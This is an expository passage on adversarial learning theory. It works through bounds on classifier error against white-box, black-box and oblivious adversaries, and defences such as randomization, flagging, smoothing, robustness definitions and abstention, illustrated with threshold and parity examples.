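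György and his co-authors conclude that statistical learning has the wrong objective for systems meant to reason deductively. Deductive problems have definite correct answers, and they think a system should get every well-formed problem right, not just do well on average over some distribution. They urge researchers to make exact learning, which Dana Angluin formalized in 1988, the explicit goal. The methods they suggest include carefully chosen examples and training on the intermediate steps of a solution.

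Their theorems support only part of this. They show that learning a rule exactly from random examples takes a very large number of them, even for linear rules, but not that a new objective would make exact learning practical. In the paper's own experiment, a language model trained to write out its steps on simple logic problems scored 100% on new problems of the kind it had trained on, but fell slightly short of exactness on problems from a different generator, scoring 99.9%.

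The paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply, but the four researchers discuss several objections in it. One is that current methods may achieve exact learning anyway, as developers keep finding failures and adding training data to fix them. The researchers accept that this is possible, and that newer models often fix the failures reported in older ones, but they argue that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable where one could be catastrophic. Another objection is that nobody could confirm that a model had achieved exact learning. For example, checking a neural network on every pair of 20-bit numbers would take about 1.1 trillion tests. The researchers answer that exact learning is still worth pursuing when it is hard to verify, and they hope formal verification methods will make exhaustive testing unnecessary.

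## How much does the adversary need to know?

An adversary can force 100% error if the error region contains at least one input, but it has to find such an input first. The proof in the second section gave the adversary both the classifier h and the target f. Many adversaries know less, and may see only h's answers or have to choose their inputs before the training data exist. These limits make the search longer and can halve the expected error, but for thresholds the error stays far above the ordinary error rate.

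The table gives figures for a threshold classifier trained on 1,000 examples, with its cut halfway between the two closest examples that have different labels. Its error on ordinary inputs averages about 0.05%. The figures for search effort are from the earlier worked example, where the true cut is 0.5 and h's cut is 0.50015.

| Adversary | What it knows | Expected error on a repeated input | Inputs it must try first |
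|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | h and f | 100% | none |
| Black-box | h's answers and the correct labels, for inputs it tries | 100% | about 6,667 random ones, or at most 13 chosen ones |
| White-box without the target | h and the training data | about 50% | none |
| Oblivious | f, P and the learning procedure | about 50% | none |

### White-box adversaries

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box adversary knows the training inputs, f, h, P and the learning algorithm when it chooses the test inputs. If the classifiers are thresholds, it doesn't need to search for an error, because h is wrong on every input between its own threshold and the true one.

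Knowing h without f helps the adversary less than knowing both. Suppose the adversary sees h and the training data, but the true cut is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4991 and 0.5012. Just to the right of its own cut, h gives inputs the label 1, which is wrong only if the true cut lies further right. The probability of that is about a half. An input just to the left is also misclassified with a probability of about a half, and h is more likely to be right on inputs further away. The adversary can therefore expect an error of at most about 50%.

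For singletons, knowing h is nearly enough for the adversary. If none of 10,000 training strings of 20 bits has the label 1, the learner has to guess which string the target labels 1, and its guess is right about once in a million times. The adversary can then submit the one string that h labels 1, and h will almost certainly be wrong on it.

### Black-box adversaries

A black-box adversary can submit inputs and read the answers, but it cannot see inside h. The simplest way for it to find a mistake, used in Goodfellow's calculation, is to draw inputs from P until h gets one wrong. This takes 1/r tries on average, where r is h's ordinary error rate. Two classifiers in the letter-recognition experiment of Goldwasser and colleagues had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%, which correspond to averages of 28 and 77 tries. To be 99% sure of finding a mistake, the adversary should allow for 126 and 352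 tries, respectively. It has to search only once, because it can then repeat the mistake it found.

The adversary needs the correct labels to search for a mistake. The output of h doesn't show whether it is correct, so without the labels the adversary doesn't know when to stop. Spammers can see for themselves whether a picture is explicit, but an adversary working with medical scans might need a specialist to read each one.

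Choosing the inputs can make the search much shorter. Suppose the adversary can get the correct label of any number between 0 and 1. It first tests the midpoint of the interval. If h and the target disagree there, it has found a mistake, as happens at 0.5 in the worked example. If they agree, both cuts lie in the same half, and the adversary tests the midpoint of that half. After k rounds of agreement the two cuts are at most 2^(−k) apart, so if they are 0.00015 apart, the adversary must find a mistake by the 13th round. If more training data brought the cuts a thousand times closer together, the random search would take a thousand times as long, but this one would need only ten more rounds.

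Searching for a mistake by random sampling is sometimes infeasible. For example, with singletons on 128-bit strings, a wrong h disagrees with the target on just two strings, so an adversary sampling from uniform P would have to draw about 2^127 strings to find one of them.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because the owners guard the model's parameters. They also think query limits can counter most black-box attacks. They were writing about attacks that alter an image slightly. A query limit looks less promising against repetition, because a limit strict enough to stop a search of 28 inputs would probably also hinder ordinary users.

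### Oblivious adversaries

An oblivious adversary fixes the test inputs before the training sample exists. Natural changes in the inputs are also oblivious, since a new disease does not depend on which classifier a hospital has trained. Even against an oblivious adversary, every learner has a high expected error on some input for some target.

Let f and g be two rules in C that disagree with probability q under P, and let x be an input on which they disagree. Then for every learner, randomized or not, the probability of a wrong answer on x is at least

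(1 − q)^n / 2

for at least one of the targets f and g.

The proof applies the previous section's comparison of two rules to a single input x that the adversary names in advance. With probability (1 − q)^n, all n training inputs miss the region where f and g disagree. The learner then answers f(x) with the same probability p whether the target is f or g. It therefore errs with probability p if the target is g and 1 − p if the target is f, and these add up to 1. Averaged over all samples, the two error probabilities add up to at least (1 − q)^n, so the larger is at least (1 − q)^n/2.

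If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.50001, P is uniform and n = 1,000, then q = 0.00001, (1 − q)^n is about 0.99, and the bound is 0.495. The adversary could choose 0.500005 as the test input and whichever threshold is harder for the learner as the target. The learner that cuts halfway errs on this input with probability 0.495 under both targets, so the bound is exact. With a million examples, thresholds 0.00000001 apart give the same bound. If the adversary repeats the input, an expected error of 49.5% means a test error of 100% in nearly half of runs.

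Goldwasser and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which P always produces the same input. If two rules agree on that input, then q = 0 and the bound is exactly 1/2, however many examples there are.

No general bound for oblivious adversaries can exceed 1/2, because a learner that answers by coin flip is wrong half the time on any input. A predictable learner can do much worse. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, describe a threshold learner that puts its cut immediately after the largest training input labelled 0. This cut is never above the true one. An adversary who knows f and the learning procedure can submit an input 0.00001 below the true cut, and the learner gets it right only if a training input landed between that input and the true cut. With 1,000 examples, the learner is wrong 99% of the time, although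 the adversary has seen neither h nor the data.

White-box access thus raises the guaranteed error from 1/2 to 1 and lets the adversary succeed against the specific h the learner returned. But for thresholds, even an adversary who never sees h can defeat a guarantee of at most 10% error on every test distribution. For parities, q is 1/2, and with 30 examples the bound is about one in two billion, which fits the earlier finding that 30 examples nearly always identify a 20-bit parity.

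### More data corrects any given input, but not the worst one

In the two-threshold example, the adversary brings the thresholds closer together as n grows, but more data helps if the target and the test input stay fixed. For example, with P uniform and the true cut at 0.5, the halfway learner misclassifies an input at distance z above the cut with probability (1 − 2z)^n / 2.

| Training examples | Wrong on 0.501 | Wrong on 0.50001 | Wrong on the worst input for h |
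|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.9% | 49.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 49.0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in a billion | 40.9% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | practically never | about 1 in a billion | 100% |

Each of the two fixed inputs is eventually almost certain to get the right label, but 0.50001 takes about a hundred times as many examples as 0.501. Mathematicians call this pointwise convergence: the error on each input goes to zero, at a speed that depends on the input. A guarantee against every Q would need uniform convergence, where one sample size is enough for all inputs at once. Here no sample size is, because some inputs always lie closer to the cut than the data can resolve. (Learning theorists also use "uniform convergence" for a different statement, about how well a sample estimates the error of every rule in C.)

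Pointwise convergence requires that the input not lie exactly on the true cut and that it lie where P produces data. If the true cut is 0.5, the target labels 0.5 as 1, but the halfway learner puts its cut above 0.5 in half of all samples, so its error on that input stays at 50% for every n. If instead the true cut is 0.55 and P never produces anything between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner's cut settles near 0.5, so it keeps labelling 0.52 as 1 when the correct label is 0.

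A learner can therefore overcome a shift in the test distribution by collecting more training data, if the shift was fixed in advance and the test points stay in regions that the training data cover.

### Keeping the classifier secret

If the defender hides h and gives no feedback, the oblivious bound applies again. For thresholds with the halfway learner, complete secrecy reduces the expected error from 100% to about 50%, which is still a thousand times the ordinary error rate. Secrecy is also hard to maintain where users can see the classifier's decisions. For example, anyone who posts a picture finds out whether the website blocked it.

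An adversary without access to h can train a substitute, find an input that the substitute gets wrong, and submit it to the real classifier. Fenaux and colleagues call this a transferable attack. The attack gains almost nothing when the substitute and h are halfway learners trained on separate samples. Their cuts fall on the same side of the true cut only by chance, so the attack succeeds at most about half the time.

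A substitute is useful when it makes the same mistakes as the target. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine such attacks across 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against small alterations. Against undefended classifiers on CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more, on average, than attacks built on the best defended substitute. Against defended classifiers, even the weakest defended substitute outperformed the undefended ones by 4.6 points. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, the two differences were 25 and 1.7 points. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence, and the defender can benefit from concealing this. The experiments cover only small alterations and single attempts, so they do not measure how well secrecy works against repeated attempts.

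### Answering at random

A classifier can also make a new random choice each time it answers. Let p(x) be its probability of error on x. If the adversary submits x 1,000 times, the classifier makes about 1,000 · p(x) mistakes, whereas one that always gives the same answer on x makes either none or 1,000. The highest error that any test distribution can cause is the largest p(x), and a white-box adversary will look for the input where p(x) is largest.

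In the worked example, the training data don't determine the labels of inputs between 0.4991 and 0.5012. A classifier could flip a fair coin for every input in this gap and answer normally elsewhere. It would be right everywhere outside the gap and wrong half the time inside it, so even an adversary who knows f and everything about the classifier except the coming coin flips can expect to force only 50% test error. But the average error on ordinary inputs would double, from 0.05% to 0.1%.

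Randomness cannot guarantee a learner test error much below 50%, because the two-target bound also holds for randomized learners. Coin flips remove the adversary's advantage from seeing h, but the oblivious bound still applies.

The learner must make a new random choice for every answer. If it picks a random cut in the gap once and keeps it, the classifier is fixed, and an adversary who can examine or query it can again force 100% test error. Even halving the error may not achieve much, because a spammer whose picture gets through half the time needs two attempts on average.

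*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) applies the idea to detectors that flag manipulated images. Suppose a fixed detector catches 99.9% of them. An attacker with a complete copy of the system can try a few thousand manipulated images offline, keep the few that pass, and send only those. The paper therefore uses a large bank of small detectors, each based on a few dozen randomly chosen neurons of the classifier, and draws a new selection of detectors for every incoming image.

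An image's chance of passing is then the share of possible selections that miss it. An attacker who has copied the bank can estimate this share for each candidate image and send the one with the highest share. Fisher and colleagues want the bank to be so large that an attacker cannot find an image that fools all of it, even if one exists. They report near-perfect detection on ImageNet with few false alarms, but that does not prove that such an image is hard to find.

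### Limits on computing power

The white-box proof assumes that an adversary who knows h and f can also find an input on which they differ. This is trivial for thresholds, but for two arbitrary programs it can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. That difficulty protects a classifier only if its ordinary error rate is extremely low. At an error rate of 1%, the adversary can find a mistake in about a hundred random draws, however complicated h is.

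Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss define two ways to win a contest in which both sides have limited computing power. They measure computing power by the number of logic gates in a circuit, which corresponds roughly to running time. The defender labels each input and may also flag it as suspicious.

- An adversarial defence publishes a classifier with low ordinary error and a flagging rule. Against every attacker up to a given size, either the classifier answers mostly correctly, or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.
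- A transferable attack is a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing any classifier. Every defender up to a given size often mislabels these inputs, and none flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

The second definition is stricter than the one Fenaux and colleagues use, because it requires one attack to work against every defender of limited size. Each of its two conditions is easy to meet alone. An attacker can send inputs so unusual that no small circuit labels them correctly, or it can pass on natural inputs that nobody would flag. Repeating one input throughout a batch does not usually qualify, because natural batches rarely contain duplicates and a small circuit can detect them.

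Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has a defence or a transferable attack, provided the winning side has roughly the square of its opponent's resources. A defence against attackers limited to a million steps might need about a trillion steps. The proof relies on no cryptographic assumptions, but it guarantees success only for some input lengths, at least half of them in a limiting sense.

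The argument models the contest as a zero-sum game in which each side picks a circuit. Each side has a best random mixture of circuits, and a mixture of relatively few circuits does almost as well. Combining these few into one circuit produces the quadratic gap. If the game favours the attacker, its mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender publishes an ordinary learned classifier and keeps one coin flip secret. The coin determines whether the defender flags the inputs that its mixture flags or those that the mixture and the published classifier label differently. When the labels differ, at least one must be wrong.

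This guarantee is weaker than the word "defence" suggests. For a classifier with 1% error, one version of the theorem gives either an attack that makes every smaller defender err at least 10% of the time, or a defence under which attackers cause less than 25% error or change the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, detecting so small a change could take hundreds of millions of inputs. The theorem also does not show whether a given task has the attack or the defence.

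*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) showed that every learnable task has a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark, which is a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner prove that the model is theirs. The newer theorem simplifies this result by removing the watermark from the list, and it gives stronger guarantees for the other two.

### Defences for classes of bounded VC dimension

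A simple defence works for thresholds against attackers of any size. The defender learns a rule h that fits the training data. To decide whether to flag an input, the defender runs ERM twice, once with that input added to the data under the label 0 and once under the label 1. If both runs find a consistent rule, the data don't determine the label, and the defender flags the input. The target and h both fit the data, so both runs succeed on any input where the two differ, and the defender flags every input that h gets wrong.

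In the worked example, the rule flags every input strictly between 0.4991 and 0.5012, which is 0.21% of ordinary inputs. If the adversary repeatedly sends 0.5001, the classifier still mislabels every copy, but the rule flags them all.

The method depends on rarely flagging ordinary inputs, and a low VC dimension does not ensure that. For singletons on 20-bit strings, after 10,000 examples labelled 0, any string that has not yet appeared could still be the one labelled 1, so the rule would flag about 99% of ordinary inputs.

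Głuch and colleagues state in the earlier paper that any task whose target comes from a class of bounded VC dimension has a defence against attackers with unlimited computing power. Their defender may examine a whole batch of inputs before deciding whether to raise an alarm, and its size is polynomial in the VC dimension and 1/ε. But the defender still has to fit rules to data, which is computationally very hard for some classes. Goldwasser and colleagues say explicitly that their own algorithm is efficient if the learner can perform empirical risk minimization efficiently.

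### An attack that relies on encryption

Gluch and colleagues also construct a classification task with a transferable attack. The task uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each input consists of the public key, one readable bit and one encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In natural inputs the two bits are equal, so a classifier can label them all correctly by copying the readable bit.

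The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another, chosen independently, next to it. It knows the correct label because it chose the encrypted bit. A defender without the secret key cannot label these inputs noticeably better than by guessing, and cannot tell them from natural ones. Every defender of feasible size is therefore wrong about half the time. This matches the bound for oblivious adversaries, but here the defender lacks computing power rather than information, because with unlimited power it could work out the secret key from the public one and label every input correctly.

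The task also has finite VC dimension d, because a class of N rules has dimension at most log₂ N. Here that bound is the number of bits in a pair of keys. If the encryption is secure, bounded VC dimension alone cannot guarantee a defence of feasible size.

That security is an assumption, since nobody has proved that suitable encryption schemes exist, though cryptographers widely believe they do. The earlier paper by Głuch and colleagues relied on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and is believed to require a stronger assumption. Its example was not a classification task in the usual sense, because an input could have several valid answers.

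Some such assumption seems hard to avoid. Głuch and colleagues prove that a transferable attack by an attacker no larger than the defenders it beats yields two distributions that are easy to sample and far apart, but that circuits of the defenders' size cannot distinguish. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography. The result does not produce a standard cryptographic tool, because sampling from the pair may require access to examples of the learning task.

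Gluch and colleagues leave open whether some classification task has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the stronger side has less than a quadratic advantage. They construct a task that has neither when the advantage is just below quadratic, again under cryptographic assumptions, but an input to that task can have many valid answers. Their proof does not carry over to classification, where two different answers to the same input cannot both be right.

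## What if the adversary cannot submit any input it likes?

So far the adversary could submit any input, as many times as it liked. Repeating a mistake depends on this freedom, and how much error remains depends on how the freedom is limited. Banning duplicates helps little unless the classifier is wrong on only a few inputs. Limiting how strongly the test inputs may cluster restores the ordinary guarantee, weakened by a known factor. Limiting how far the adversary may move each natural input works well if natural inputs are not close to the true boundary. Otherwise the error can stay at 10% however much training data there is.

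### Banning duplicates

Suppose a website rejects every input it has already seen. The worked example showed that this doesn't help when the error region is an interval, such as the one from 0.5 to 0.50015. Even if inputs have only nine decimal places, that interval contains 150,000 of them.

If the domain is finite and test inputs must be distinct, the adversary can run out of inputs that h gets wrong. If h is wrong on m inputs and the test set contains N, the error is at most m/N. For example, a wrong singleton on 20-bit strings disagrees with the target on two strings, so its error on 1,000 distinct strings is at most 0.2%. But m can also be very large. The rules "left ≥ right" and "left > right" on pairs of 20-bit numbers differ on only about one pair in a million, which is still 1,048,576 pairs. If h uses one rule and the target is the other, the adversary could send a million different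 pairs and h would get every one wrong.

The website could also reject near duplicates. If test inputs must lie at least 0.001 apart, only one fits into an interval of length 0.00015. This protection is weaker in two dimensions. Suppose the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and the target and h each split it along a vertical line. If the lines are 0.00015 apart, the error region is a thin strip as tall as the square, with room for 1,001 points at that spacing. The filter would also reject inputs from honest users. If 1,000 of them each sent a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it would reject more than half of the numbers.

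### Limiting how strongly the inputs cluster

A different restriction allows repeats but limits how much more common any kind of input can become. Suppose that Q gives no set of inputs more than L times its probability under P:

Q(A) ≤ L · P(A) for every set A.

If A is the error region, this becomes err_Q(h) ≤ L · err_P(h). With an ordinary error of 0.05% and L = 100, the test error is at most 5%. An adversary who knows the error region can reach this bound by making every input in that region 100 times as likely. In the worked example, where the ordinary error is 0.015%, the adversary would need an L of about 6,667 to force an error of 100%.

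The bound holds for all such Q at once, including one the adversary chooses after examining h. The learner therefore doesn't have to identify the target exactly, but it needs about L times as much data. By the bound in the first section, a threshold learner needs about 106 examples to get an error of at most 5% on inputs from P, with 99% confidence. For the same guarantee against every Q with L = 100, it needs about 10,600.

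Banning duplicates is a special case. If P is uniform on M strings, each string's share of a test set of N distinct strings is at most M/N times its probability under P, so L = M/N.

This restriction also rules out some changes in the data that involve no attacker. Q must give probability zero to anything that P never produces, so no value of L covers a disease that was absent from the training scans. L also depends on Q, so we cannot determine a suitable value from the training data. Someone has to justify it from knowledge of where the test inputs come from.

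The limit must also apply to each test input given all the earlier ones. If it applied only to each input separately, an adversary could submit 1,000 copies of a single draw from P and satisfy it with L = 1. Applying the limit given earlier inputs prevents this when P is spread smoothly, because the first copy makes the second certain, which would violate the limit for any finite L.

### Smoothed online learning

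Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) study a game with this stricter condition in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a rule, the adversary picks a distribution, and an input is drawn at random from that distribution. The learner then sees the correct label. The adversary may base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but the density of its distribution may not exceed 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. Here 1/σ corresponds to L, and the uniform distribution corresponds to P.

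Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, explain why this helps with thresholds. The learner keeps track of the interval that must contain the true cut and puts its cut in the middle, so each mistake at least halves the interval. An adversary with unlimited precision can keep placing inputs inside the remaining interval and force mistakes indefinitely, but a smoothed adversary can't be sure of hitting an interval shorter than σ.

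With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes on average. After 18 mistakes, the interval is less than 0.000004 long, so the chance of a mistake in each later round is below 0.02%, which adds about two more mistakes over the whole game.

For a general class C, the learner can replace C with a finite list of rules. If C has VC dimension d, then for any η there is a list of at most (41/η)^d rules such that every rule in C differs from some rule on the list with probability at most η under the uniform distribution. Under a smoothed distribution, the two rules differ with probability at most η/σ, so the learner loses little by considering only the list. Without smoothing, the adversary could choose only inputs on which a rule differs from its replacement on the list.

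An adaptive adversary can still make its inputs depend on one another, and the usual VC arguments require independence. In the 2020 paper, Haghtalab and colleagues handled this with a stricter kind of list, which has to be infinite for some classes of finite VC dimension. In the 2021 paper, they removed the need for this stricter list by comparing the adversary's inputs with independent uniform draws.

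Suppose σ = 0.01 and we make 2,000 independent uniform draws in each round. We accept each draw with a probability proportional to the adversary's density at that point, scaled so that we accept 1% on average. The first accepted draw has exactly the adversary's chosen distribution, and the chance that a round has no accepted draw is about two in a billion. The adversary's T inputs are therefore almost certainly among 2,000 · T independent uniform draws, so they rarely land in a small region if those draws rarely do.

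Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that the learner makes at most about √(T d ln(1/σ)) more mistakes than the best rule in C, apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. For some classes no learner can do much better. In the realizable case the best rule makes no mistakes, so the learner's error rate tends to zero as the game goes on. As the cluster tightens, a fixed classifier's error can grow in proportion to L, but the bound for this learner grows only with the square root of ln(1/σ), because the learner corrects its rule along the way.

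### Small changes to natural inputs

Most research on adversarial inputs restricts the adversary in another way. Chance draws a natural input x from P, and the adversary may replace it with any input in a perturbation set U(x), such as all inputs within distance r of x. To cause an error, the adversary needs a natural input close enough to a mistake. The usual definition of robust error is

P(x : h(z) ≠ f(x) for some z in U(x)).

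Here the correct label of the natural input counts as correct for every altered version of it.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, for any choice of perturbation sets. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that some rule in C has zero robust error. Without that assumption, the learner can still come close to the lowest robust error in C.

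The learner may have to return a rule from outside C. To see why, take 3m inputs so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. Every rule in C labels all 3m inputs 1, but beside each of exactly m of them it has a flaw, a nearby input that it labels 0. No two rules share a flaw, so C has VC dimension at most 1. Let P be uniform on the 2m inputs where the target has no flaw nearby.

Every training label is then 1. After m examples the learner has seen at most half of the 2m inputs that P produces, and it can't tell the rest from the m inputs that P never produces. Every rule in C has m flaws. Averaged over the possible targets, at least m/2 of these flaws lie beside inputs that P produces, so the robust error averages at least 25%. The rule that always outputs 1 would have no robust error, but it isn't in C. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into one class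 of VC dimension at most 1. No amount of data is enough to learn this class robustly if the learner must return a rule from it.

Their own learner takes a majority vote of rules in C, each of which fits a small group of training examples and all their altered versions. The bound on the number of examples is roughly proportional to d times the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and rules swapped. The dual dimension can be nearly as large as 2^(d+1), so the bound can be exponential in d. For linear rules, the dual dimension is only proportional to d, so the bound grows roughly as d².

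*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives an error bound linear in d, of order d log(n)/n, for a learner that sees all the altered test inputs before it labels any. The learner looks for a rule in C that fits the training examples and everything within r of them, and is constant within r of each altered test input. Each altered input lies within r of its original, so the rule gives both the same label. The learner therefore makes the same errors on the altered inputs as on the originals, which are independent draws from P, and a standard counting argument limits those errors.

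This learner needs the stronger assumption that some rule in C has zero robust error at radius 2r, because the altered input can be r away from its original and the rule must be constant for another r beyond that.

### What zero robust error means for thresholds

Suppose the true cut is 0.5 and r = 0.05. The adversary can move a natural input from 0.52, where the correct label is 1, to 0.49, where even the target outputs 0. The assumption that the target has zero robust error therefore requires a margin of r on each side of the cut, so that P produces nothing between 0.45 and 0.55. The batch learner's assumption doubles the margin, so that P produces nothing between 0.4 and 0.6.

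With a margin, a slightly misplaced cut does little harm. If P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 outside the gap from 0.45 to 0.55, and h's cut is 0.50015, the classifier is still wrong on 0.5001. But the adversary can cause errors only with natural inputs between 0.55 and 0.55015, so the robust error is about 0.017%.

If P is uniform with no gap, the target's own robust error is 10%. For parities, the target's robust error is 100%, because flipping one bit that the parity uses always changes the correct label. Gourdeau points out that under uniform P, the rule that always outputs 0 does better, with a robust error of 50%.

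The usual definition makes sense when small changes never alter the right answer. Gourdeau suggests that this generally holds for photographs of boats and dogs, but not for handwritten digits, where a small change can turn a 3 into an 8.

### Judging each altered input by its own label

An alternative definition compares h with the target on the altered input itself:

P(x : h(z) ≠ f(z) for some z in U(x)).

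The target now has zero robust error under every P, so a margin is no longer necessary. But any mistake by h now counts as an error on every natural input from which the adversary can reach it.

For thresholds under uniform P, the adversary can move any natural input within r of the error region into it, so the robust error is 2r plus the length of that region. With r = 0.05 and h's cut at 0.50015, the robust error is 10.015%. The adversary could turn about a tenth of the natural inputs into copies of 0.5001, so it can still repeat one mistake on that share of the test set.

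The table gives averages for the learner that cuts halfway between the closest examples with different labels. The third column shows the most that a Q with L = 100 can achieve.

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error with L = 100 | Robust error with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 10.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 10.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 10.00005% |

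More data reduces the error when clustering is limited, but it hardly changes the robust error, which drops to zero only if the learner finds the exact cut.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied this definition for bit strings in which the adversary may flip a limited number of bits. A learner that identifies the target exactly is robust against any number of flips, and exact identification is necessary for zero robust error if the adversary may flip every bit.

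Flipping a single bit can be enough to defeat a learner with perfect ordinary accuracy. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every string that P produces. One rule outputs the first bit and another outputs the second. A learner can't tell from the training data which rule is the target, and each has zero ordinary error when the other is the target. But if the adversary flips the first bit of any natural string, the rules disagree on the result. By the same comparison as before, h has a robust error of at least 50% when one of them is the target.

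Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to almost every class. If the adversary can flip one bit and P can be any distribution, only trivial classes can be learned from a number of examples polynomial in the length of the strings. A trivial class contains at most two rules, and if it has two, they disagree on every input. Under the usual definition, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable. This doesn't conflict with the first result, because the usual definition compares the learner with the best robust error in C, and the simplest version of the theorem assumes that error is zero.

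Under uniform P, the alternative definition sometimes, but not always, requires identifying the rule exactly. It does for parities, because flipping one well-chosen bit turns any input on which two different parities agree into one on which they disagree. A wrong parity therefore has a robust error of 100% against an adversary who can flip one bit.

Small perturbations do less harm when the target is a long monotone conjunction. Suppose strings have 100 bits and the target outputs 1 when 50 particular bits are all 1. The learner will almost certainly never see an example labelled 1, so it keeps its initial rule, which requires all 100 bits to be 1. This rule can be wrong only on strings that the target labels 1. An adversary who can flip seven bits can reach such a string from only about one natural string in ten million, so the learner is very robust to this adversary, although it has learned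 nothing about which bits matter. But if the adversary can flip 25 bits, the robust error is about 56%.

Gourdeau proves that the number of examples needed for monotone conjunctions grows at least exponentially with the number of flips allowed. Under uniform P, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the string length, but not if it grows faster.

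Giving the learner extra information may not remove the difficulty. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) let the learner ask whether its rule agrees with the target everywhere within a certain distance of a training input. If the two disagree, the learner receives a counterexample. For many classes, no learner succeeds under every P if this distance is shorter than the adversary's reach. The paper gives learning algorithms that work under every P when the two distances are equal. A query that covers all possible strings is the equivalence query that Angluin used in exact learning.

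For linear rules on continuous inputs, the number of queries can be unlimited, so Gourdeau and colleagues also limit the adversary's precision. An adversary of precision τ can use a mistake only if h is wrong on everything within τ of it. For thresholds with τ = 0.001, this means the error region must be at least 0.002 long. After 1,000 examples from uniform P, the halfway learner leaves an error region that long in only about 2% of samples. In the other 98%, the adversary has no usable mistake, however far it may move the inputs.

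### Small error regions in many dimensions

On the line from 0 to 1, an adversary must be able to move inputs by about a quarter of the range to bring half of them into a tiny error region in the middle. With many dimensions, a much smaller change can be enough. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed this in 2018 for uniformly random strings of k bits. As Gourdeau and colleagues report, an adversary who can flip on the order of √k bits can raise the error from 1% to 50%.

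This is because nearly all random strings have about the same number of 1s. Strings of 10,000 bits have 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose h is wrong on every string with at most 4,884 1s, which is about 1% of all strings. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 1s, so an adversary who can flip about 116 bits (1.2% of the string) can move any of them into the error region. Flipping about 233 bits is enough for 99% of strings.

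A differently shaped error region would not protect the classifier, because by the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, any other region of the same size is within reach of at least as many strings. The result therefore holds for every classifier and target that disagree on 1% of strings, regardless of how the learner found the classifier.

Reducing the ordinary error only slowly increases the number of flips the adversary needs. If h is wrong on one string in a million instead of one in a hundred, the adversary needs about 238 flips to reach an error of 50%, roughly twice as many. The attack becomes impractical only when the error region is extremely small. If h is wrong on a single string, for example, the adversary needs about 5,000 flips.

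In 2019, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the result to other distributions that concentrate in a similar way. It applies to a particular collection of photographs only if their distribution also concentrates this way.

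## Is it enough to let the classifier abstain?

The limits in the previous section don't cover a spammer who can send any picture as often as they like. Another option is to leave the adversary unrestricted and let the classifier decline to answer. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. It outputs h(x) if x is in S and otherwise rejects x. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Kalai and Kanade suggest in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) that a person, or a more expensive medical test, could then deal with the rejected inputs. For thresholds, abstention defeats every adversary while rejecting almost no ordinary inputs, but for singletons and intervals it can mean rejecting nearly all of them.

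### Errors and rejections

A selective classifier has two costs:

err_Q = Q(x : x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)),

rej_P = P(x : x is not in S).

It is easy to make either one zero, by rejecting everything or by rejecting nothing. The difficulty is to keep both small.

Goldwasser and colleagues count errors on the test inputs but rejections on ordinary ones, because no useful classifier can be guaranteed to reject few test inputs. If the adversary sends only inputs that P never produces, the right response may be to reject them all. However, the rejection rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. If an adversary replaces 30% of the ordinary inputs, the rejection rate rises by at most 30 percentage points.

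A selective classifier may also reject some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained on light-skinned ones. A selective classifier might reject many of those faces, which can also be harmful. The researchers would prefer that developers collect more diverse training data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all.

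### Rejecting everything in doubt

The most cautious classifier rejects the whole disagreement region. It accepts an input only if all consistent rules in C give it the same label, and then outputs that label. In the realizable case the target is a consistent rule, so that label is correct. The classifier therefore never errs on an input it accepts, and err_Q = 0 for every Q, including one the adversary chooses after seeing everything.

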